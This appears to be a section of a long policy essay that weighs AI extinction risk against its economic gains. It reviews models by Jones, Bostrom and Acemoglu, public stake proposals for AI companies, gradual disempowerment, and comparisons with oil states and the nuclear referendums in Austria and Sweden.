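### Paying to reduce the risk

A society can also spend money to reduce the risk from AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national income in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head.

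How much a society should spend on AI safety depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction after a decade, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

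Nobody knows these numbers, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of national income. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or the money did little good. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't give the exact right number.

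These estimates leave out future generations. Giving weight to just one, the size of today's population, raises the main estimate to 29.5 percent.

The result weakens the idea that a society must either accept the risk or give up the gains. It also gives a reason not to leave safety budgets to developers, who would bear only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe. Jones suggests further research on a tax on AI chips to pay for safety work.

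### The argument that delay costs lives

A superintelligence might be able to cure diseases and reverse aging, so waiting to build one can mean more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but is also in danger without it.

In this paper, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to publicize the dangers of superintelligence, counts only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If superintelligence made that possible, launching it at once would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everybody is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

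These figures compare launching now with never launching. When people can wait for safety research, the best delay depends on the starting risk and on how quickly research reduces it:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
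| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress often makes waiting pointless.

The short delays depend on Bostrom's assumption that everyone has the same constant chance of dying, one in 40 a year, which overstates the harm of waiting. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But under Bostrom's assumption, 2.5 percent of people die during that year. Launching at once would have saved four fifths of them, which is also about 2 percent of the population. The benefit and harm of waiting nearly balance, and the best delay is only eight months.

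The actual death toll of 170,000 people a day is about 0.8 percent of the world's population each year, because most people are not close to the end of their lives. At that rate, waiting a year loses about 0.6 percent of the population and still lowers the risk by 2 points, so the best delay becomes roughly ten years.

Other assumptions matter as much. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk is 50 percent and research cannot reduce it, the best policy is to launch at once. If people also value each later year 3 percent less than the one before, the best policy is never to launch. If life after launch would also be twice as good, the best policy is again to launch at once.

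Bostrom's more detailed versions favor moving quickly until superintelligence is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, since researchers could study the actual system. When he adds tests that a dangerous system is likely to fail, he finds that letting the results decide the launch date is better than fixing it in advance. But he points out that tests help only if those in charge are willing and able to act on them. A last-minute pause would require the developer, or a government with power over it, to hold back the most valuable product ever made.

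People would also disagree about when to launch. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst-off usually favors an earlier launch. This is the most serious moral argument against delay, but it doesn't show that those people would choose the gamble, since, as Bostrom acknowledges, many of them care about their grandchildren.

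### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström objected that Bostrom's paper considers only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) adds that most people would never accept a large risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000, and that many care about future generations. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he calls Bostrom's silence on consent "shockingly elitist".

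Counting future people would probably make the largest difference to how much risk is worth taking. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Someone who only wants to avoid dying of old age has little reason to worry about the billions who might have lived later. But voters and governments rarely give much weight to people in the distant future, so a model that counts only existing people may be closer to how societies decide.

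Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving research into secret military programs or creating a powerful apparatus to enforce it. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he added that a full answer would need to include other important factors. Häggström thinks such disclaimers let Bostrom avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. That is unfair, because the paper's title says that it concerns "existing people", but readers can easily miss this qualification. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, introduced the paper as "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

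### When damage cannot be undone

Bostrom and Jones mostly consider a single catastrophe that kills everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study harms that people survive, such as mass unemployment, cyberattacks or disinformation that damages democracy. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. A disaster may happen, after which some sectors cannot switch back.

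It is better to adopt such a technology gradually, because society learns more about the risk of disaster while it waits. The economists start with a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen and, if one does, an average wait of 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8 percent, and more sectors can safely switch to the technology. The economists also assume that half of the sectors using it would be unable to stop, and that the damage would be one to five times what those sectors produce with it.

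With these numbers, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. The better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with its abilities, so there is more to lose from being stuck with it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay matters relatively little. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, adoption should instead be faster when growth is faster.

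Without regulation, companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. For example, a social media company could profit from AI that floods its platform with disinformation. Acemoglu and Lensman propose higher taxes on sectors where AI does more damage to others or, if governments can't tailor taxes to each sector, a temporary ban on AI in the most dangerous ones.

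The decades-long timelines in these results are much less reliable than the reason for waiting. The model assumes that people learn about the danger just as quickly whether or not they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if people learn mainly by using it, early trials in a few sectors would be better than waiting everywhere.

Their equation also implies that if every sector could always switch back, society would have no reason to wait and could adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive. A society that keeps more control can therefore enjoy the benefits sooner, which is close to the opposite of trading control for benefits.

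### The average person

Jones's calculations mostly concern a person with average American consumption, but he points out that rich and poor people should accept very different levels of risk. In his example with risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average would accept a risk of up to 26 percent to become ten times richer, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 6 percent. A person whose income stayed the same should accept no risk for other people's growth.

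Recent models include inequality. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace end up worse off, while others, such as doctors and teachers, gain by using it. In that model, taxes could in principle leave everyone better off. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that inequality rises only temporarily if production still needs human thinking, but necessarily rises once it no longer does. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), AI labor goes disproportionately to people who are already wealthy, so households compete to build up wealth before it arrives.

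Political power appears much less often in this literature. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) formally models a shift in economic power and warns that this shift could undermine democratic institutions. But it leaves to future research the long-term effects of taxes and shared ownership, which are among the main ways a public could respond.

### Putting a price on control

Jones and Bostrom give collective control no value of its own. In their main models, people either die or live better than before. These models include no outcome in which people survive and grow rich but can never again remove whoever governs them. Acemoglu and Lensman come closest by including harm to democracy, but they measure it as lost output.

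In the worked example with risk aversion of 2, a tenfold rise in consumption raises the value of life from 6 units to 6.9. If living without collective control took away half a unit, the acceptable risk of extinction would fall from 13 percent to about 6 percent. If it took away 0.9 units, or 13 percent of the value of a rich life, it would cancel the whole gain, and society should accept no risk. With logarithmic utility, losing control would have to reduce the value of a rich life by 28 percent to cancel the gain.

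Nobody knows how much to deduct for the loss of control, and people who think liberty should not be traded would refuse to name a figure. But leaving control out of the calculation assigns it a value of zero, which is harder to defend than almost any other figure.

Collective control also affects the chance of disaster, which these models mostly take as given. A developer that can ignore a failed test is more dangerous than one that has to stop. If trading control for AI's benefits weakens outside checks, the formula should use the resulting higher risk.

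### The case for using numbers anyway

Modelers can reply that every policy involves this trade-off, even if no one writes it down, and that an explicit number at least lets other people dispute it. A government that bans or allows a technology has judged whether its benefits are worth the danger. Governments already put a price on lives when they decide how safe to make roads and factories.

That defense is persuasive, as long as nobody mistakes the models' output for a measurement. The models are most useful for showing what someone must believe to hold a position. In Jones's model with risk aversion of 2, for example, even infinite wealth cannot justify a chance of extinction as high as Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent. A developer that continues under such an estimate must expect much longer lives, think that extra money stays unusually valuable to people as they get richer, or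 believe that stopping wouldn't reduce the risk.

Economists can also estimate the risks of AI development and the losses from delaying it without deciding how to weigh them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a government that limits both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay it will tolerate. He reports danger and lost services separately. In his main scenario, which uses forecasters' judgments, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control.

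Gan considers a developer that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path up to a year late. Because computing power quadruples every year, after a year's delay the developer would need only an eighth of its computers for work that would originally have taken half, and could use the rest for more safety research. In one version, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

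A legislature could use those two figures to decide whether the loss was worth it, or ask for a stricter limit. But the 8 percent figure depends on safety research being productive enough to meet both limits, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

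## How the gains would be shared and whether the promise would hold

Growth from AI will help most people only if some of the money reaches them. In 2026 Sam Altman, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, who agree on very little, all took up the idea of giving the public a stake in the AI companies. Their plans differ enormously in how much they would pay and who would cast the votes that come with the shares. Each plan also depends on payments continuing decades from now, when the recipients may have much less power to insist on them.

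### The proposals

OpenAI set out its proposals for sharing the gains from AI in a 13-page policy paper in April 2026. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) quotes the paper's call for a fund that gives "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments of their own. The fund could own shares in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI. *OpenAI unveils new deal blueprint for superintelligence* reports that the paper also suggests a levy on companies that cut costs by replacing workers with automated systems. The paper commits OpenAI to nothing beyond some research grants. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which introduces the paper, calls the ideas "early and exploratory".

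Altman's next proposal was more specific. He and other OpenAI executives had suggested that each leading American AI company give 5 percent of its equity to a public fund, according to an early July Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). They modeled the fund on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

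Trump had already told reporters in June that "pieces" of AI companies could go to the American public. In February 2025, he ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* (Leddy) quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, as saying that "no formal fund exists, and one cannot be created by executive order". The administration has bought stakes in companies anyway. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Cato estimate that it has some kind of ownership interest in 20 of them.

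The bill Sanders introduced on June 18 would compel companies to take part. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. As Leddy explains, the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, including data centers and advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. Any company that refused to pay would owe a $1 million penalty on top of the tax. That penalty is trivial next to the $426 billion that half of OpenAI would be worth.

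The latest offers came in October. Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, which could donate to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund would be a wholly owned company, and that Anthropic's board could add another 2 percent of Anthropic's shares each time Anthropic's value rose by half. A day later, Elon Musk promised one SpaceX share to every child in America. CNN's *Elon Musk says he will give a SpaceX share* put the gift at about $10.7 billion and said Musk had not explained how the children would get the shares.

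The payments in this table assume that a fund pays out 5 percent of its value every year, divided equally among 340 million Americans:

| Proposal | Value of the shares | Yearly payment per person | Who votes the shares | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $1,029 | A federal commission | Binding if Congress passes it |
| Altman's plan, six companies | $800 billion | $118 | Not specified | Voluntary, and may need Congress |
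| Altman's plan, OpenAI only | $42.6 billion | $6 | Not specified | Voluntary, and may need Congress |
| Anthropic's fund | $48 billion | $7 | Not specified | Company pledge, subject to stockholder approval |
| Musk's gift | $10.7 billion | None; one share per child, worth about $146 | Not specified | A post on X |

Anthropic has not promised to pay everyone, so the $7 only shows the size of its pledge.

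### What the money could do

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, presents the payment of just over $1,000 per person as a beginning. A family of four would receive about $4,100 a year, which would matter to a poor household. The same family would get $25 from a 5 percent stake in OpenAI.

Neither sum comes close to replacing the income from a job. Prospect, a British magazine, notes that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. The Sanders fund would pay out $350 billion a year, about 3 percent of that. If AI eliminated a tenth of all wages, the fund could replace less than a third of the loss, even if it paid only the people who had lost their jobs.

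That comparison is somewhat unfair to the idea, because companies whose AI replaced a tenth of all work would probably be worth far more than they are now. A fund that owns their shares would grow as the need for it grew, unlike a fixed payment. But if competition makes AI cheap, the insurers and retailers that use it may keep most of what they save on wages, or pass it on to customers. OpenAI's April version handles this better than the 5 percent plan, because its fund could own shares in those companies too.

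In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke understand Altman's fund as a one-time gift that the government would spend until it ran out. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year and share prices rose by 10 percent a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade, or roughly $410 per American per year, and the fund would then be empty. They would prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which pays out from its returns.

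Even a permanent fund might have to sell shares. Fast-growing companies often reinvest everything they earn, and if they paid no dividends, the fund could pay citizens 5 percent of its value each year only by selling 5 percent of its shares. The Sanders fund, which would start with half of each company, would own 47.5 percent after one year of sales and about 30 percent after ten. Rising share prices could keep the payments up, but the public would lose voting power with each sale.

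### Income without votes

Ownership usually brings both income and votes, but recent American deals show that a government can take one without the other. The U.S. government's stake of nearly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel came without board seats. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* describes the opposite arrangement at U.S. Steel, where the government obtained a "golden share" that lets it veto plant closures and other major decisions but gives it no equity.

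Altman's plan would share income but hardly any control. Even if the public's 5 percent carried full voting rights, the holders of the other 95 percent could always outvote it. Whether a person received $6 or $1,029 a year, they would have no more say than before in whether OpenAI trained a more powerful model.

Sanders does want to share control. He said that Americans must have "the ability to slow it down", and his bill would create an Independent Commission for Democratic AI to vote the public's shares. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority, but it could not pass its own plans if all the other shareholders opposed them. Gioino reports that the public would also get half of the board seats. Both powers would be weak in a company whose founders held shares with extra votes, unless the bill overrode those extra votes.

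The public's control would also depend on the commissioners. The president would nominate all seven from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. A president determined to beat China could look for nominees who would vote for faster development. Voters would still have an indirect way to influence the companies, which a check would not give them.

A society can control AI companies without owning them. A Congress willing to take half of every AI company could presumably also pass a law limiting how fast they build. Owning shares would still help, because directors see a company's plans before regulators do and can object without waiting for new legislation.

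An American fund would also give people in other countries no say. Sanders justifies the tax by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", yet only Americans would receive the dividend. Divided among 8 billion people, the same $350 billion would come to about $44 each. Internazionale's *L’impero statunitense colpisce ancora* (2026) goes further, arguing that Americans would profit while other countries supplied land, water and electricity for data centers and paid high prices for AI because Washington restricts Chinese competition. The essay calls this a new form of imperialism, although it also describes host countries that have pushed back. A billion-dollar data center in Kenya has stalled, and the Philippines resisted an American request for legal immunity in a planned economic zone. Governments can still bargain if they have something the companies need, but many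 people affected by AI live in countries where no company is seeking to build a data center.

### Why the payments might stop

A commitment problem arises when someone makes a promise that they will later have the power and a motive to break. A government might sincerely promise every citizen a share of AI's profits, but a later government might be able to stop paying without suffering for it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how that could happen without any AI system seizing power or any politician planning it. They think governments serve people's interests partly because of elections, but also because governments need people. For a state, the argument runs as follows:

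1. Governments now tax people's work, recruit them as soldiers and officials, and rely on most of them to obey the law voluntarily. This gives governments a reason to educate people and listen to them.
2. Companies replace workers with AI, since those that refuse lose business to those that do not. Wages shrink, and the state comes to live mainly on taxes from AI profits.
3. The state uses that revenue to support people who no longer earn a living. They depend on it more, while it depends on them less.
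4. AI takes over much of the work of police, soldiers and administrators. Fewer humans are in a position to refuse a bad order, and better surveillance makes protests easier to stop.
5. Cutting people's payments or their rights now costs the government little.

The third step is a problem for every plan in the table. Kulveit and colleagues write that redistribution would give the state "economic leverage over humans", whereas today taxpayers have leverage over the state. A dividend that replaces lost wages would therefore make people more dependent on the state. They also describe a stage of "relative disempowerment" in which people stay prosperous while their influence declines, so generous payments would not be evidence that the danger had passed.

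The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series by Drago and Laine, extends the argument to companies, which offer high salaries and good benefits because they need talented people. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments. The series also draws on research about ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power spread more widely once rulers needed them.

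Suppose a dividend costs a government 10 units a year. If the government stopped paying it, people would work less and pay less tax, and the government would lose 30. It would probably also lose the next election, which its leaders value at 15. Breaking the promise would save 10 but lose 45, so the government keeps paying. The argument would fail if those losses fell below 10.

Now suppose AI does nearly all the work, and the economic loss from breaking the promise falls from 30 to 2. The government would still lose 17 by breaking it. The political loss of 15 is alone more than the 10 it would save, so it keeps paying. It stops only if AI also makes elections matter less. If leaders can monitor and persuade voters, and so expect a political loss of only 5, they would lose 7 by breaking the promise and save 10.

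Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to show that people will lose their economic leverage and that their political power will weaken along with it. They support the second claim by arguing that companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and that politicians may increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass. Both developments seem plausible, but neither follows automatically from the loss of economic leverage, and whether the promise holds depends on the second claim.

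Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, accepts both claims to explore a worst case. He argues that once elites no longer depend on other people, they will have no incentive to support a basic income and will have reason to undo reforms such as public education. He calls this a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while companies still needed many human workers, those workers would keep some of their leverage. Drago and Laine themselves say that an incentive does not guarantee an outcome, because cultures and institutions are strong and slow to change.

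### Evidence from oil states

Several states have relied on oil revenue in the way a future state might rely on AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on "rentier states", whose governments get much of their money from selling resources and so need less from taxpayers. These governments can buy the loyalty of important groups, and people who pay little tax tend to be less involved in politics.

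The evidence that oil harms democracy is disputed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing resource income did not generally make governments more authoritarian.

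Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the damage began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had previously gone mostly to foreign companies. If they are right, it matters who receives the money. AI profits that stay with private companies would resemble oil income before the 1970s takeovers, while a large state-owned fund would resemble oil income after them. This is a reason to worry about a fund controlled by whoever holds office, but not about public ownership itself.

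Norway is the best evidence that a state can share such wealth and remain democratic. Prospect puts Norway's fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. The government usually aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund each year, or nearly $12,000 per person, and the money pays for public services rather than checks to citizens. Hill and Menke note that the fund now contributes more to the budget than oil earnings do.

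Norway was already a stable democracy with capable courts and officials when companies found oil there in the late 1960s. It still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work, so it has never reached the second step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Norway shows that strong institutions can manage a windfall, but not that they would survive if the state no longer needed its workers.

Alaska comes closer, since it has no state income tax and has long relied on oil for much of its revenue. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and for decades it calculated the amount by a formula set in law. In 2016, after oil prices fell and left a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature has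 to approve the dividend each year like any other spending, so the governor could veto it.

Many Alaskans were furious. In 2018 they elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend, but legislators have mostly continued to pay less than the formula requires because they also need the money for schools and other services. The payment has survived, but it depends on a political choice that Alaskans argue about every year. The state constitution does protect the fund's principal, the invested money that produces the returns, so no governor can spend it by vetoing a dividend.

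Alaska's experience suggests that a promise can partly fail even if democracy survives, and that a legal guarantee protects only what it covers. A family relying on $1,000 a year from the dividend could adjust to a veto that halved it. If the family had lost its jobs to AI and the dividend were its whole income, the same veto would be a disaster.

Two Gulf monarchies, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, have funds of around $1 trillion each, by Hill and Menke's figures, and have supported their citizens generously for decades even though those citizens cannot vote their rulers out. This shows that payments can last without democracy, at least while rulers want to keep people loyal, which is reassuring for anyone who cares only about income. But even these rulers need human soldiers and police, and AI might free a future government from that need too.

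### Owning the companies it regulates

A public stake might also weaken the control the public already has. DeHaven writes of the government's current relationship with AI companies that it "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". If the government also owned a stake in them, any strict rule could reduce the value of that stake. Prospect cites Norway, which still licenses Arctic oil and gas projects despite its environmental ambitions. Prospect also suggests that Altman may see 5 percent as a cheap way to protect OpenAI from regulation, and even raises the possibility that the offer is a bribe.

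The conflict grows with the size of the public's stake. A safety rule that reduced the value of AI companies by 20 percent would cost each American about $1.25 a year if the public held a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, and about $206 a year under the Sanders bill. Hardly anyone would notice the first loss, but the second would give every household a reason to oppose the rule. So although the Sanders bill would give the public more control than the other plans, it would also give the public the strongest motive not to use that control.

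Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The government would not have paid for the shares, but a fund that owned half of the companies would still bear half of the losses, and this would hurt people who had come to rely on the dividend.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* also raises the danger that a government with a stake in AI companies would bail them out if they failed, as governments bailed out banks in 2008. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, objects that a wealth fund would tie social programs to the industry's success. He also points out that OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that included audits and incident reports much like those OpenAI's paper now recommends. He acknowledges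 that the company may have objected to the bill's details or to a single state making the rules. Still, OpenAI's record is a reason to judge the offer of shares separately from the offer of oversight.

Mother Jones' *One SpaceX share per child* (2026) calls such gifts "just a misdirect", because they do nothing about people's worry that AI is developing too fast. That is a fair description of the gifts, but a society could accept the shares and still regulate the companies. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes and argue that critics overlook their "civic dividends". People who own part of a company may well take more interest in how it behaves.

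The conflict of interest is also not entirely new. A government that taxes profits already gains when companies do well, and it usually regulates them anyway. A fund's designers could reduce the conflict it adds by separating its managers from regulators and by investing across the whole economy, so that a rule for AI companies would affect only a small part of the fund. But investing so broadly would also give up most of the votes the fund could have held in AI companies. A fund designed to provide income safely is therefore a poor tool for control, and a government that wants both would do better to use legislation for control.

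### Taxes instead of shares

Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing AI to help people who lose their jobs to it. An ordinary tax has practical advantages over a fund. It can reach every business that profits from AI, including banks and retailers that no AI fund would own. Congress can change the rate as it learns how much the technology earns. A tax also doesn't require the government to seize property from shareholders, so it avoids DeHaven's complaint that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources they already owned.

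The main drawback of taxing profits is that the revenue can come well after a company has become valuable. OpenAI has spent far more than it earned while becoming worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company without profits owes no profit tax. Owners of shares gain from that rise in value immediately. For the present 21 percent federal tax on corporate profits to raise the $350 billion a year that the Sanders fund would pay, companies would need to earn about $1.7 trillion in additional profit.

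Taxation does not solve the commitment problem either, because a later Congress could repeal the tax or spend the money on something else. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this kind of state, which is funded by taxes on AI profits and no longer needs its citizens' work. The choice between taxes and shares affects who pays and how soon, but people would depend on the government's goodwill under either.

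### Voting without economic leverage

Pensions are the best evidence that law and voting can protect people whom the economy does not need. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. That protection may soon face a hard test in the United States, where Congress will find more money for Social Security, the public pension system, only if voters demand it. Hill and Menke write that the system needs another $2.6 trillion by 2032 to maintain its benefits, and that recipients otherwise face a 22 percent cut.

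But pensioners live among workers whom the state needs. Those workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so they have their own reasons to defend pensions. If most people had no economic leverage, they would lack such allies. There is no clear example of a majority in that position keeping control of its government for long, or of a majority losing control because AI had replaced its work.

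History also partly supports the view that people need more than votes. Carvalho argues that industrial countries built their welfare states to ward off socialist revolution. If so, governments kept their promises partly because they feared their own people, and AI-powered policing might remove that fear.

A society can make the promise harder to break by writing the payment itself into its constitution, whereas Alaska protected only the principal. It can also give people shares in their own names, as *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposes for adults. Confiscating shares that people already own is harder for a government than approving a smaller dividend. But families short of money may sell their shares at once, and millions of tiny holdings have almost no influence on a company unless someone organizes their votes.

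Anthropic's fund is much weaker on this point. Its recipients would own nothing and could not replace the people who decide what to give them, unless the rules that Anthropic has yet to publish give them those rights. The company may be sincere, but the public would have to trust it to keep its promise.

Drago and Laine would address the problem earlier, by building AI that makes people more productive, so that companies and governments continue to need them. This would preserve people's economic leverage as well as their income, but such AI has to compete with AI that does the whole job for less. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest at least measuring it, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If that share rose quickly, voters would have some warning that their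 bargaining position was weakening.

The order in which a society makes its demands therefore matters. AI companies still need workers, electricity, customers and permission to build, so a legislature can now demand votes or binding guarantees in return for its cooperation. If it accepts a dividend first and asks for control later, it may have little left to offer.

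## What happened with nuclear power, genetically modified crops and early industry

Nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and the factories of early industrial Britain all came with promises of abundance and with risks or losses for people who had not agreed to them. Austria rejected nuclear power outright, and Europe delayed GM crops for years. British workers lived with the factories for decades before they had much influence over the terms.

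### Weinberg's Faustian bargain

The physicist Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and helped invent the type of reactor that most nuclear plants still use. In *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy*, published in *Science* in 1972, he wrote that "we nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain with society". The engineers offered almost unlimited energy from breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they burn. In return, they asked society for constant vigilance and for institutions that would last much longer than most have.

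This is close to the reverse of the bargain over AI, because Weinberg asked the public to keep control of nuclear material for centuries, not to give it up. Later generations would have to keep control even if they wanted to stop. In *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, Weinberg wrote that the nuclear system, "once started, can hardly be abandoned", because even a bankrupt company's reactor needs somebody to look after it. He also expected nuclear sites to need wartime levels of security. He admitted that this meant gaining order at the expense of freedom, but hoped to confine the loss to about 5,000 square miles and 200,000 workers.

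The size of the system mattered as much as the safety of each plant. Weinberg wrote *Nuclear Energy* after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He supposed that each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a serious release of radioactivity. At that rate, the world could expect one such accident every 200 years with 100 reactors, but one every two years with the 10,000 that a nuclear-powered world might need. He doubted that the public would accept that. He also thought Three Mile Island showed that experts had probably underestimated human error.

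The economist Allen Kneese specialized in cost-benefit analysis, but he told the Atomic Energy Commission that it could not settle whether to accept nuclear power. In *The Faustian Bargain*, he argued that the benefits of nuclear power are easier to count than its hazards, and so may seem more real. Cost-benefit analysis also assumes that it hardly matters who gains and who loses, but nuclear waste would burden people who never used the electricity. He concluded that neither physicists nor economists could legitimately make the choice, and asked Congress for "an open and explicit decision". Congress instead kept voting on budgets and particular projects, while utilities ordered or canceled reactors one at a time.

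Kneese and Weinberg disagreed about how long the waste would need isolating. Kneese cited estimates of at least 200,000 years. Weinberg thought 1,000 years would do, since by then the waste would be no more dangerous than the uranium it came from. A public that accepted nuclear power in the 1970s was therefore taking on a duty whose length experts disagreed about by a factor of at least 200.

### Austria and Sweden vote

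Austria's parliament unanimously approved a nuclear plant, and construction began at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in 1972. Four years later the government launched a campaign to teach people about the benefits and safety of nuclear power. It started an argument instead, and by 1977 large crowds were demonstrating against the plant.

On November 5, 1978, after the plant was finished, Austrians voted on whether it could start. They rejected it with 50.47 percent against, a margin of about 30,000 out of nearly 3.2 million valid votes, and the plant never ran. It had cost roughly €1.4 billion in today's money, or about €185 for every Austrian at the time.

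The vote is an imperfect measure of what Austrians thought about reactors, because Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. He stayed, and won the next year's election easily. Still, parliament banned nuclear power a month after the vote, and attempts to lift the ban faded after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Austrians had voted before both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so they knew much less about serious accidents than later voters would.

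Refusing was also fairly easy for Austria, which gets most of its electricity from hydropower. The country built a coal-fired station near the unused plant, and its neighbors went on building reactors. The vote counts against the inevitability claim because it shows that a society can refuse a technology even after paying for it, but it doesn't show that one country's refusal stops others from adopting it.

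Sweden's referendum, on March 23, 1980, was more complicated. It was not binding, and voters had three options:

| Option | Reactors | Ownership of nuclear plants | Share of ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phase out nuclear power, but use up to 12 reactors in the meantime | No change | 18.9% |
| 2 | The same | State and municipalities | 39.1% |
| 3 | No expansion, and close the six working reactors within ten years | No change | 38.7% |

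Every option on the ballot formally called for ending nuclear power, so nobody could vote to keep it permanently. Voters also couldn't choose public ownership together with a quick exit. The two options that together won 58 percent of the vote allowed the number of working reactors to double first, and the number later doubled.

Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. In 2009 the government gave up the plan, and six reactors still supply about 30 percent of Sweden's electricity. Ownership changed little, so the outcome was closest to option 1, which had received the fewest votes.

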